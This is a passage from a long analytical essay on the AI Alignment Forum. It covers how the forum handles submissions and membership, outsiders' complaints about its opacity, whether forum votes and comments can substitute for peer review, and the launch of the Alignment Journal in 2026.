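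A submitted piece also goes onto LessWrong immediately, whether or not the forum eventually accepts it. Readers can discuss it there, and the author can edit it. According to Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the author's profile page lists pending submissions. A piece already published on LessWrong cannot go through the queue, so its author has to ask the team by chat or email to consider it.

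Habryka's main objection to review queues was that an author may spend dozens of hours on a post, wait several days without any response and then learn that nobody will see it. Immediate publication on LessWrong addresses this, because even an author whose piece the forum rejects has usually had some readers and comments. The reaction on LessWrong also helps the administrators decide. For example, if several forum members are already discussing a submission there, it is probably a good fit.

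A commenter in the 2021 thread proposed letting members work through the queue, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow, because this would be faster and easier to expand. Habryka wanted administrators to review submissions for a few months first, to learn what problems came up before handing the work to volunteers.

LessWrong's moderators review a new user's first post or comment and may reject it if they think it doesn't suit the site. Someone new to both sites may therefore need approval from LessWrong as well as the forum, despite the promise of immediate publication.

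The official rules seem to have stayed the same since then. The forum's About page still had the August 2021 text in November 2026. People can also crosspost "quick takes", short notes like TsviBT's, to the forum, although the 2021 FAQ does not mention them.

### Why membership is like being a curator

Habryka explained in 2021 that being a member of the forum was more like being a curator than an author, and that most people with posts on the forum were not members. Habryka compared members to journal editors, reviewers and members of conference committees. Researchers don't expect to join a journal's editorial board before they submit a paper to it, and Habryka thought they should see the forum the same way.

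The comparison with journal editors fits members' role in promoting work. A member who promotes poor work lowers the quality of the forum for everyone, which is a reason to choose members more carefully than authors. But members can also publish their own work without review, which journal editors normally cannot do. A researcher may want this privilege and have no interest in promoting anyone else's work, and the forum has no separate status for such people.

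The FAQ's figures suggest that much of the forum's content came from outside the membership. By August 2021 the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of nearly two posts and eight comments a day since the beta. That is well above the roughly one post and three comments a day that the 34 respondents to the beta survey had predicted they would write between them. The totals may include older posts imported from the Agent Foundations Forum, so they don't fairly test that prediction.

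### How the team chooses members

At the launch, the team planned to recruit moderators from four research organisations and let them invite members, since the moderators would know their colleagues better than the site's developers did. The forum also had a short application form for regular LessWrong contributors who wanted to point out their best work and for full-time researchers in neighbouring fields.

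By 2021 the application form carried a warning that the forum accepted very few new members, and a recommendation to post on LessWrong instead. The team did not reply to individual applicants. It kept their submissions and consulted them when it next decided to invite people, so Habryka thought "information submission" would be a better name than "application".

In one of these rounds, before a MIRI writing day, a moderator went through the old applications and approved only three or four people. Others could become members because the moderator recognised their name from good alignment work, or because they had attended an event whose participants the team thought should join. For someone already commenting on LessWrong, the moderator planned to ask themselves whether they would reliably promote that person's comments to the forum. If so, making the person a member would save the effort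 of reviewing each new comment.

The 2021 FAQ describes a similar route. The administrators watch both sites and may invite someone whose LessWrong posts and comments regularly reach the forum. Working on alignment professionally, even very well, is not enough. The team is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited to see the person's work. Habryka added that the team almost never invited anyone without a long record of good contributions, and that for a borderline candidate it might look for references and ask others in the field whether the work had helped them.

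The team expected membership to grow slowly and only occasionally. The 2018 and 2021 FAQs, written nearly three years apart, both give a figure of 50 to 100 members, so either membership had hardly grown or nobody had updated the figure.

### The oversight board

The LessWrong team runs the forum day to day. According to the 2021 FAQ, an independent board oversees major decisions. The board consists of representatives of the main alignment research organisations and some independent members.

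The FAQ doesn't name the board's members or the organisations, or explain who appoints the members, what counts as a major decision or whether the board can overrule the team. The launch FAQ didn't mention a board, only a plan for moderators from four organisations. Moderators with invitation powers help run the site, while board members are supposed to supervise the people who run it. The submission rules don't give authors a right of appeal to the board, so a researcher who disagrees with a rejection has to take it up with the team.

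### Promotion and "Curated"

Habryka's use of the word "curator" can cause confusion because LessWrong also has a "Curated" label. LessWrong's moderators, rather than Forum members, award this label. Each week they pick posts they consider especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, and email them to subscribers. Each curated post also gets a star next to its title and a place in a special section of LessWrong's home page.

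The moderators choose Curated posts only from LessWrong's front page, which is for writing on any subject that is broadly relevant to the site's interests, likely to stay useful and meant to explain rather than persuade. Both posts and comments can be promoted to the forum, and the person promoting one considers whether alignment researchers would want to read it. A post can therefore be Curated, appear on the forum, or both. An essay on how to notice one's own mistakes could be only Curated, and a technical note on decision theory could appear only on the forum's list. LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess older posts and vote on them, determines neither status.

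## Whom did the gate keep out, and was it worth the cost?

The complaints suggest that the gate mainly kept out researchers who did relevant work but had few ties to LessWrong. A strict standard was probably justified, because writers who did not meet it could still find readers on LessWrong. But until August 2021 the moderators also left applicants without answers and kept authors guessing, which did not improve the forum's quality.

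### Two classes of user

The first objection came from a LessWrong user replying to the beta announcement in July 2018. The user hated that the site now ranked people more openly, since only those the moderators approved got omegas and forum votes, and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". The replies addressed the user's other request, for a way to filter out alignment posts, but not the complaint about status. That complaint would have been hard to resolve, because a separate score for researchers' opinions has to single those researchers out.

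A fuller version of the objection appeared the next year in the comments on *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019). The post's author had been on a retreat with many alignment researchers and found that the vast majority posted and commented little or not at all on either site. The author hadn't been able to ask them why, but guessed that the reasons included harsh criticism, downvotes and the effort of writing. One commenter who mostly stayed away added that the omegas, the special karma and the application process marked members as the officially approved experts in the eyes of LessWrong users. The commenter expected this to distort discussion because people find it hard not to care about status. This was not the commenter's main reason for staying away. The commenter also worried that votes would pull their research taste towards the LessWrong average, and found it slow to write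 comments clear enough for strangers.

The same commenter had gone through the list of forum members and thought it represented one school of thought, which Rohin Shah had called "viewpoint X" earlier in the thread, much better than it represented the field. Shah associated this school with a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and utility functions, a preference for exact precision over robustness to errors, and a desire to connect every idea to a full solution through a sequence of logical steps. Shah looked at the forum's last 20 or so posts and, leaving aside the newsletters and a retrospective, put all of them in this school. The third part of Shah's *Value Learning* sequence contained the view Shah most wanted to get across. It had received fewer upvotes than the second part, which Shah had written partly to prepare readers from viewpoint X for the third.

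This is one researcher's classification of a small sample, and Shah stressed that viewpoint X had no precise definition. The gate hadn't kept Shah out either, since Shah was a member. The lack of members with similar views put Shah off. But selective membership can make such a shortage last. Members decide whose work to promote, and promoted work is the main route to membership, so new members will tend to be people whose work existing members already like.

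### Promotion by acquaintance

The next two complaints were about how the moderators made their choices. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?* (June 2019), Chris Leong asked what kind of work gave an applicant a reasonable chance. Leong wanted enough detail for people to know what to aim for, not fixed criteria. A moderator replied that nobody had been actively promoting work or adding members for some time, and that they expected to take over the job soon. The moderator found it hard to describe what made a comment good enough. A new member then asked why they had been admitted, because other people wanted to know what got a person approved.

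In October 2019 a non-member complained that their LessWrong writing seemed to be promoted to the forum haphazardly. Their only post on the forum compared decision theories. The author thought three others were more relevant, including a question about iterative approaches to alignment that Shah had answered. Visitors to the author's forum profile would see only what other people had picked, and might take it for a fair picture of the author's work on alignment. The author asked for a better explanation of how promotion worked or more control over it and, failing that, for everything to be removed from the forum.

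Habryka named the eight people who could move such a post. The author then asked whether a post's failure to appear meant that every moderator had read it and decided against it, or that they had been too busy to notice it. Habryka thought the second was more likely and agreed that the team could probably do better. Another person who could promote posts admitted to using that power "pretty haphazardly" and wasn't sure they had ever promoted a post they hadn't known about before it went up. Nobody took up the requests for control or removal.

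That admission suggests that promotion depended partly on whom an author knew. A well-connected author could show a draft to someone with the power to promote it, while a stranger depended on one of those eight people finding the finished post. A post's absence from the forum was therefore weak evidence about its quality, though neither the author nor a visitor could have known that.

### Peter Hase's three applications

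Peter Hase's complaint, posted on 4 June 2021, is the most detailed account of the gate from outside. Hase was a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. In August 2020 he began a long review of that research. Owen Shen, already a forum member, joined him, and they finished it in April 2021 under the title "Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers".

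Hase's *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) reports that he applied for membership twice in 2020 through the forum's website. The first application got no answer, so he described his research and his PhD in the second, which got no answer either. In December Shen wrote to a moderator they knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it to the forum. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could publish it on the forum directly. Hase then applied a third time, explaining that he was working with a member, and again got no answer.

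A week before the review came out, Shen asked again. Hase only then learned that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators decided to let them in. He estimated that this was six months after his first application.

Shen published the review with Hase as coauthor. Hase could not reply to comments on the forum, so Shen handled those, along with corrections and updates. The moderator had offered to promote any comments Hase made on LessWrong, and Hase acknowledged that this would have solved the problem. He could therefore have joined the discussion, but only with the moderator's help.

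A week or two later Shen asked whether the review had changed the team's mind. The moderator refused to make Hase a member, and predicted that his posts would do just as well on LessWrong and that most would end up on the forum anyway. Nobody, it turned out, was in charge of admitting members, almost two years after the moderator in Leong's thread had expected to take on the job. The moderator did not want to decide alone and promised to ask the team, but soon said they were too busy for the next few weeks and suggested trying someone else.

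Hase's first argument was about fairness. He had reached the moderators only because his coauthor knew one of them, so a researcher with the same record but no such coauthor would have learned nothing. He later warned that the forum could look like an "old boys' club" because membership depended so heavily on trust. He also thought the forum was losing people who would have contributed to it.

Hase was particularly worried about how other academics would react. He said that candidates for professorships already avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks, except perhaps at Berkeley, because they knew it would lose them an offer. He expected AI researchers to take the subject even less seriously if they found out that its main forum was closed to them. He was also suspicious of a community's motives when its academic venue was exclusive, although he added that this community's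 strengths outweighed his suspicions.

Hase also found it strange that people had to go through LessWrong to get into a forum on AI safety, since he saw LessWrong as a site about rationality and expected most newcomers to see it that way too. He hadn't wanted the review to appear only on Twitter, where his followers were mostly academics. He proposed dividing the forum into one channel for members and another for newcomers, so that members could find good new work without leaving the forum.

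Hase thought it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get the review onto the forum. Large AI conferences reject most of what they receive, but he was comparing how easy it was to submit and discuss work, not how good the work had to be. Conferences have a submission form and reply by a set date. Hase also already knew how they worked, and Habryka pointed out that they are much harder than LessWrong for someone outside academia to enter.

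### Habryka's reply

Habryka apologised and agreed that the process was confusing, but he defended most of the policy, including the restriction. Researchers had refused to take part without it. He said the team treated applications as information and had never meant to answer each one. Hase replied that anyone who presses "submit" on an application expects an answer. He also thought the standard Habryka now described, a long record of good contributions to alignment, was clearer and stricter than anything on the form. He asked for an acceptance rate or examples of successful records, and whether his own record was good enough.

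Habryka gave no rate or examples, but he answered the last question. The team had considered Hase and decided against him, and would probably want either more highly relevant papers or very good references. Habryka admitted that the moderators might have "a particular blindspot around transparency work", another name for interpretability. Researchers in that area could publish their work in ordinary computer science venues, so the moderators missed much of it. Habryka had recently come to think the field was more important, and thought he might later feel silly for turning Hase down.

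If Habryka was right about the blind spot, the moderators were more likely to overlook good researchers in the areas they knew least, which were areas with other places to publish. This fits the 2019 complaint that the membership represented one school better than it represented the field as a whole.

Habryka said that a bug had stopped Hase from replying to comments, and that answers were slow because Shen had written to the moderator, Ben Pace, on Facebook Messenger. Pace took the messages for informal chat among friends. They should have used the site's chat button, but Hase had never realised what it was, and Shen had switched it off years earlier and forgotten about it. None of this explains why three applications on the forum's own form went unanswered.

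The largest disagreement was about what the moderators could reasonably do. Habryka estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three people working full time. He also rejected trial memberships, because almost everyone the team had asked expected people who failed a trial to be disappointed or angry. He had felt the same after internships that he knew were unlikely to lead to a job. Hase doubted that more feedback would make people angrier. He argued that nobody would have reason to feel cheated if the team promised one sentence of feedback and gave it, and that people who got no explanation were surely angrier.

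Other commenters found that the site itself was misleading people. Visitors who had not logged in saw a comment box with a submit button. If they submitted a comment, the site prompted them to log in, and if their account was not a member's, the box disappeared along with their text. Habryka called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. One commenter could not understand the confusion, because an FAQ pinned to the front page explained the whole system. A forum member replied that they had read many posts there and never noticed the FAQ.

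One of the forum's designers concluded that the system was clearly not working. The designers had found it hard to say who was suitable, so they set a high and rather opaque standard for membership and tried to make membership matter as little as possible. The designer still feared that an open forum would attract many poor comments, and argued that opening a forum later is much easier than closing it again, because closing it means deciding whom to remove. After reading more of the discussion, the designer came to largely agree with Hase, but did not know how to act on that view without creating too much work.

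### Two meanings of "closed"

Hase pointed out that he and Habryka were using the word "closed" differently. Hase called a forum closed if an ordinary person had no way to become a participant, while Habryka called it closed if writing had to meet a high standard before readers saw it. A conference that accepts a quarter of its papers is closed only in Habryka's sense, because anybody may submit one. An email list that lets its few invited members send whatever they like is closed only in Hase's.

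Hase didn't object to a high standard. Habryka argued that researchers wanted to read only good comments, which was a reason to have a high standard but not to make an applicant wait six months to find out how to apply.

Habryka's better answer was that the forum was not closed in Hase's sense either. Anyone could post on LessWrong, get replies and ask an administrator to promote the post, which was less work than submitting a paper to a journal. Someone who wants to comment on a published paper usually has nowhere to do it. Shah came to agree that outsiders could write for the forum more easily than for academic venues, but expected academics to think the opposite. Shah was one of the eight people who decided which posts to promote in 2019, but until that discussion hadn't thought of a LessWrong post as a submission to the forum, since nobody seemed to be making a considered decision about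 it. A visiting professor was therefore unlikely to see LessWrong as a way to submit work.

They also disagreed about whether to compare the forum to researchers' conversations at a conference or to the conference's published papers. Most of those conversations are private, so the first comparison makes the forum's restrictions unremarkable, while the second leads people to expect that anyone can submit. Shah thought the first comparison was reasonable for the forum in general but wrong for Hase and Shen's review, which was close to a survey article that a journal could have published.

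### What the gate cost

Two months later the forum began to accept submissions from non-members. The terms in its *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* are nearly the same as those Habryka had sketched in June in a reply to Hase. Hase's complaint may or may not have prompted the change. Habryka had also told another commenter that he had been considering a submission queue for a while, and the FAQ that introduced the new route does not mention Hase.

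The change formally met Hase's main request, since outsiders could now ask for a decision and get one, but many people probably didn't hear about it. One reader suggested announcing it in the title of the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, and the team agreed that this might be worth the extra words. In a 2023 thread where Habryka wondered whether to keep the forum at all, a user still complained of not being allowed to post there.

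It is harder to tell how much good work the forum missed, though the team had accepted that it would miss some. Suppose LessWrong users publish 200 alignment posts in a year that forum members would want to read. The forum shows 150 posts, including 135 of those 200. Members find that 90% of what they see is worth reading and conclude that the selection works well, but the forum has left out 65 of the 200 posts they wanted, or nearly a third.

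Neither side in 2021 had real figures of this kind, and Hase admitted to being very unsure how many good people and posts the forum was missing. The team could estimate the number of missed posts fairly easily, because every post it passes over stays on LessWrong. It could show members a random mix of promoted and unpromoted posts, without saying which were which, and ask how many they would have wanted to see.

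Such a test would miss the people who gave up, such as a professor whose comment was lost when the comment box disappeared. Losing them was probably more serious than failing to promote a good post, because the post still has readers on LessWrong, while a specialist who leaves takes all their later comments and corrections elsewhere. Hase's case was mainly this kind of loss. His review reached the forum, but the forum lost his part in the discussion and whatever he might have posted next.

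There are no figures for the benefits either. Habryka's evidence that researchers would have avoided an open forum is his memory of what they told the team before the launch. The retreat in 2019 suggests that a restricted forum was not enough to attract most of them. But moderators now have a reason for caution they did not have in 2018. Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon in *Raemon's Shortform*, spent 20 minutes checking whether chatbots recommended LessWrong as a place to post, and every one did. ChatGPT suggested the forum as well. Advice like this gives moderators more work from strangers to read, so either an open forum or a submission queue that gives everyone a reason would take more of their time to run.

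## Can votes and comments replace peer review?

Votes and comments have replaced only part of peer review. They can bring a good post to researchers' attention within days, but they catch errors unevenly and mean little to people outside the community. The forum's founders had hoped for more, arguing in 2018 that a website allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" than a journal or conference. In 2021 the team still described ratings from many readers as a kind of peer review.

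Peer review does several jobs. Reviewers look for errors, and their decisions help other researchers choose what to read. Acceptance certifies a paper to people who can't judge it themselves, such as a hiring committee, and publication fixes a version that others can cite. A forum may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

### Finding errors

The founders were right about speed. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), who help run ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, note in its *Proceedings* that forum comments can arrive within hours or days, while journal reviews take months. They add that a forum attracts comments from the people who are most interested, whereas an editor has to guess who those people are.

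The claim that forum review is more comprehensive is harder to defend. By August 2021 the forum had about 4.5 comments per post, including authors' own replies, and a comment may address only one sentence. Adam Shimi (2021), in *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, complained that forum posts rarely got feedback as deep as a peer review. Shah, who has written several detailed reviews in the forum's comments, thought commenters there were not very good at engaging with details, and that most did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper.

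Timing is part of the problem. A researcher who replied to Shimi went months at a time without reading the forum, to avoid distraction, and then felt little motivation to comment on a post that was two months old. A journal editor would have asked this person for a review at a time that suited them both.

Much of the careful criticism happens in private, in documents that authors share before they publish, so readers of the finished post can't see what the critics said. Shimi pointed out that readers could guess how well others had checked a post from the names in its acknowledgements, but thought this was ridiculously roundabout. Shah gives feedback privately, mostly on papers, and estimated that making it public would take about ten times as much work, because a public review has to make sense to people with very different backgrounds and Shah would hold it to a higher standard.

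Comments sometimes correct an argument. In a 2023 discussion of alignment reviews, Shah wrote that reviewers could fix the field's confused posts only if they were better reasoners than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Shah agreed that the claim was overstated, but still did not expect reviewers to catch the problems. The original comment still contains the claim, so a reader has to follow the replies to learn that Shah later considered it overstated.

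Formal reviewers miss errors too. A physicist in Shimi's thread had received only one useful comment from peer review, about a typo in an equation, and dismissed the rest as gatekeeping. Conferences also struggle to find suitable reviewers. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, slightly fewer than its main-track submissions. Each paper needed several reviews, so each reviewer had to read several papers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) has dropped its single yearly deadline, partly because assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability rather than expertise.

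### Shimi's plan for full reviews

Shimi wanted a journal mainly for research that is hard to publish at machine learning conferences. Shimi's examples were *Logical Induction*, a MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argues that training can produce a model with goals of its own. Shimi assumed that even if a conference accepted such work, most reviewers would focus on its short-term relevance to machine learning and ignore the broader questions about alignment.

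When commenters objected to a journal, Shimi suggested adding reviews to the forum instead, with tokens to reward the reviewers. An author would spend a token to request a review, and an administrator would assign a volunteer. The volunteer would have to summarise the work, explain its strengths and problems, and suggest new ideas. Once an administrator approved the review, the volunteer would receive a token to spend on a review of their own work. Long-standing users would start with a few tokens, and newcomers could earn one by writing a clear explanation of existing research.

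The tokens were supposed to solve two problems. Most posts lacked thorough public criticism, and newcomers with no contacts often got no feedback. One person who saw little benefit in a journal thought the scheme particularly valuable for newcomers and was willing to try it. Others suggested paying reviewers, or booking them for a two-hour call to read and discuss the paper together, because reviewers tend to put off open-ended work for weeks.

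Another commenter objected that Shimi was confusing review with feedback. The commenter argued that peer review is mainly quality control, so its comments tend to be narrow. The most valuable feedback is a suggestion, such as combining two ideas, and researchers are more likely to get that in a private document, a comment section or a coffee break. The commenter therefore thought the forum was already better suited than a journal to helping authors, though it could still improve.

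In 2021 Shimi and colleagues set out to write full reviews of forum posts themselves. This needed no tokens, but it relied on a few people being willing to do slow work for little reward.

### What a written review can add

A decision theory paper by Abram Demski shows what readers can gain from a review. Demski wrote it for ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference. The organisers asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract", a short assessment that appears next to the author's abstract. *An Alignment Journal: Features and policies* (2026) reproduces both abstracts of Demski's paper.

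The paper is about updateless decision theory, or UDT. Roughly, an agent that follows UDT acts on the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything. Demski asks whether such an agent would choose to keep following UDT or to modify itself to follow something else. The abstract says that earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions and presents the paper as a new attempt. In this attempt, the agent can communicate with itself at other moments, which gives it less reason to modify itself.

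The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, thought the paper's most significant contribution might be its formal definition of a "fair" decision problem, which Demski's abstract does not mention. If a problem punishes an agent for using a particular theory, whatever the agent decides, the agent's poor result would not be evidence about whether the theory recommends good decisions. If researchers could agree on which problems are fair, they would have a better way to compare theories.

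Herrmann also described the two main theorems informally. In certain fair problems, an agent that believes it will follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second theorem gives conditions under which this belief is self-fulfilling. Herrmann warned that the results still need strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic.

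The most useful caveat was that the framework treats two copies of an agent that see different colours in the same way as one agent that might have seen either colour. This suits UDT better than it suits theories in which an agent revises its beliefs after each observation, so the framework is of limited use for deciding between the two kinds of theory. Demski had acknowledged this in the paper, but someone who read only the abstract would not have known it.

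The reviewer abstract didn't change the theorems, but it gave readers a better idea of why they might matter and where they might not apply. A forum comment could do the same, but nobody has to write one, and it would appear below the post among the other comments. The organisers chose this example to illustrate the value of reviewer abstracts, so the average one may be less helpful.

### A second look after a year

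Votes on a new post direct attention quickly, but they record first impressions. The LessWrong team has therefore run an annual review since 2019, according to Habryka's appeal for funds on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects. The review covers both LessWrong and the forum. Users nominate posts from an earlier year and cast preliminary votes, which don't count towards the result but help reviewers decide where to start. Anyone can then write a review of a nominated post, and a final vote follows.

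The review under way in 2023 covered posts from 2021, so its verdicts came at least a year after publication. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. The forum had averaged roughly 650 posts a year up to August 2021, so perhaps one in seven was nominated. Habryka gave no figures for voters or completed reviews.

The delay makes the review better at judging influence than at preventing mistakes. For example, Habryka's appeal quotes Shah's assessment of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Shah said it made the problem of models that acquire their own goals much more prominent, and that the resulting conversation was a vast improvement on the relative public silence before it. No one could have known this in the week the work came out. Habryka chose the quotations to attract donors, so they are probably more favourable than most reviews.

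Habryka hoped the annual review could do more for alignment research. Many people, including researchers and staff at Open Philanthropy, had said over several years that the field needed more review. Habryka agreed, but in a 2023 post asking for reviews of alignment work gave two reasons for not creating anything official. The field had not settled on its basic concepts and methods, which made shared standards hard to set, and Habryka did not have time to maintain a review system well. The annual review already had good software and voters who were active in alignment, so Habryka asked those who wanted more review to try reviewing alignment posts there, as a stopgap and an experiment.

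Habryka had found it useful to review a series of dialogues between MIRI researchers and their critics, because doing so suggested new directions for work. Habryka was also planning a long review of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, partly to have something to link to when people asked for an opinion of the report.

Habryka had named Shah as someone who wanted more review, but Shah had mixed feelings. Shah expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing, rather than check its details. A commenter suggested that reviewers cover importance and details in separate sections. Shah replied that academic reviewers usually deal with importance briefly, by confirming that a paper addresses a recognised problem and adds something new, then spend most of their effort on the details. Alignment researchers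 can't do this as easily because they disagree about which problems matter.

Someone from the LessWrong team found this attitude self-defeating. Researchers who were frustrated by poor reasoning and thought their own was better could write good reviews themselves. They could review only the work they considered worth the trouble, and the system could grow gradually. If reviewers disagreed about a prominent post, the team could publish it with the reviewers' objections, so that readers would at least know it was controversial. Shah answered that everyone already knew this, because almost any work in the field is controversial outside the group that produced it.

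Shah and the team member both thought detailed reviews could be useful, but neither was sure they were worth the time of the few people qualified to write them. Shah said a good review shows whether the evidence in a paper is stronger or weaker than it appears, which is hard to work out alone. The team member thought detailed reviews might help most soon after publication, and broad assessments about two years later. The annual review therefore comes too late for much of what the founders had promised.

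The annual review's coverage is also limited, as it mostly directs readers back to work already on the two sites. Users could nominate work that had appeared elsewhere, but the team had done little to advertise this option. The leading posts that commenters listed were all conceptual.

### Outsiders and the permanent record

A high score on the forum does not help much with a university job application. *Features and policies* notes that academic institutions regard review on forums as informal, so experts also get little credit for reviewing there. A young academic therefore gains less from even a thorough public review than from acceptance at a selective conference.

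A new journal does not automatically solve this. A sceptic in Shimi's thread argued that certification works only if the venue is prestigious, and cited an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as a cautionary example. Another commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they were published there. Mainstream conferences were becoming more welcoming. They had introduced keywords for safety research, and authors who published under them would become reviewers the next year.

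The forum also has no equivalent of a journal's final version. Authors can update their posts, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel count as an advantage because published work can improve. But an argument that someone has cited may later disappear from the post. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel considered letting authors update journal papers while keeping the original available, marked as the reviewed version.

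Authors can get a stable record without reviewers by putting a paper on arXiv, which keeps earlier versions. They can then discuss it on the forum, as Demski and Garrabrant did with *Embedded Agency*. This doesn't settle who will check the paper or why an outsider should trust it.

### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 a group of researchers announced the Alignment Journal to address these questions. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a co-author of *Proceedings of ILIAD*, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. In the journal's first announcement, the group argued that there is too little careful review because it benefits everyone but gives reviewers little in return. They also argued that forums avoid the delays of formal publishing but generally sacrifice certification and legitimacy.

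The journal grew out of an experiment in publishing papers from the first ILIAD conference, which had about 120 participants in 2024. The organisers needed more than eight months to publish nine papers. They randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough, and the overall quality was good.

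The journal has eight senior editors, who make its scholarly decisions: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Its seven advisers are Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vince Conitzer, Marcus Hutter, Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Tsimerman. They include both forum regulars and established academics. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* (2026) links to forum profiles in the biographies of Kosoy and Murfet, but not in those of Saxe, a neuroscientist, or Van Roy, a Stanford engineering professor.

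Unlike authors on the forum, the journal's authors have a right of appeal to the full group of senior editors. Advisers may also agree to hear complaints against the editors.

The journal pays its reviewers. *Features and policies* suggests $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent. Reviewers would also get $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and including the abstract, would earn:

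2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

The organisers expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. They considered this reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They admitted that payment might look odd to other academics, and that editors might reward their friends. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money. At ODYSSEY, where reviewers could earn up to $500, the first reports were prompt but later replies to authors were slower. The conference also had deadlines, so it is unclear how much the promise of money helped.

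Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper. If the editors accept it, the journal publishes the reviewers' names by default, and reviewers may sign the reviewer abstract. The organisers hope this will encourage honest discussion and still give reviewers public credit. Authors cannot dictate the abstract, but they can withdraw their paper if they find the abstract unacceptable, so reviewers may soften some of their criticism. Readers get an abstract only for accepted papers, whereas anyone can see criticism of a bad post on the forum.

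The journal borrows one useful practice from forums by listing papers under review and letting any researcher volunteer to review them, although an editor still decides whether the volunteer has the right expertise. The organisers also planned to announce submissions on the forum, which could recruit interested readers who write good comments and give them a reason to finish a full review.

Reviewers and authors may use AI. The organisers were considering giving reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, at $30 to $50 a paper, but probably only after the reviewers had written their own. Otherwise everyone might concentrate on whatever the software had found.

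### Work between a blog post and a conference paper

The journal began with foundational research, meaning work that improves the theory or basic concepts of alignment. In its first announcement, it gave priority to work that deserves more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a standard benchmark. A paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model or dataset. A theorem can meet this test, as can a conceptual argument that is "precise enough to be wrong". The journal also welcomes experiments that test such a claim, and rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems.

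Many typical forum posts and company papers would not qualify for the journal. The editors will normally reject research agendas and opinion essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They will also reject most benchmark papers, and interpretability results that describe what researchers found inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Even if the journal succeeds, therefore, votes and comments could remain the way most forum posts are judged.

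The organisers expected their first papers in April 2026 at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish within about a month of submission. They began by inviting selected authors. On 22 October, *The Alignment Journal: Our Approach and Related Projects* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced that anyone could submit. The organisers now call reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

After submissions opened, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. Together the four papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed, and two had none. It is too early to judge the journal, but this shows that offering to pay reviewers does not immediately attract enough qualified ones.

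### The case against formal review

Several commenters in 2021 thought a journal would harm the field. One argued that journals often publish work a year or more after it was current, while preprints and conferences let researchers build on one another's results faster. The same person feared that a specialist journal would isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI and do little for their careers. Shimi replied that computer scientists depend on conferences for prestige, and could publish longer versions of their conference papers in the journal afterwards. The 2026 journal accepts extended conference papers if they contain substantial new results or analysis.

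The sceptic who had warned about prestige also objected to the timing. They thought a journal would be fairly bad in 2021 but might be worthwhile within one and a half to three years, if conferences began to reject many great papers and more professors at leading universities worked on safety. The second condition looks easier to meet now, since the editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Conferences have also expanded, but Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel still saw no good venue for conceptual and mathematical alignment research in 2025.

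One critic doubted that prestige could ever come at the right time. The critic argued that researchers motivated by catastrophic risk often choose a subject because academics neglect it, and that many will have moved on by the time it is respectable enough for a journal to certify. This may be true of some researchers, but neglected work still needs checking, especially since fewer people might notice an error by chance.

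The lack of shared standards is a more serious problem. Shimi thought that alignment was not ready for a textbook because the fundamentals differed between research agendas. For the same reason, reviewers may agree that a proof is correct but not that the result helps to align an AI system. An editor can choose reviewers from the paper's own school of thought, who will approve it too easily, or from a rival school, who may repeat the arguments Shah was tired of.

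The journal's criteria partly avoid this. A paper must be correct, improve our understanding of intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Reviewers therefore don't have to agree that the whole field should care about it. The reviewer abstract can state which assumptions readers need to accept.

This works less well for more speculative arguments. In the comments on *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* (2026), a researcher argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and lack even basic concepts. The researcher asked whether the journal would consider very speculative philosophy, while recognising that reviewers would find it especially hard to judge. One of the organisers called this a big question and asked for examples of papers the journal should be willing to publish.

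## What share of alignment research has appeared on the forum?

In early 2022, the forum held about three-quarters of the alignment research that one team had gathered by hand from the forum and arXiv. Including the arXiv papers that the team's software picked out lowers the forum's share to about 30%. That share has almost certainly fallen since, because the main machine learning conferences accepted about 15 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2022. The forum may publish as many posts as it used to, or more, but no consistent yearly count of its posts exists for 2022 to 2026.

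### More than the first users expected

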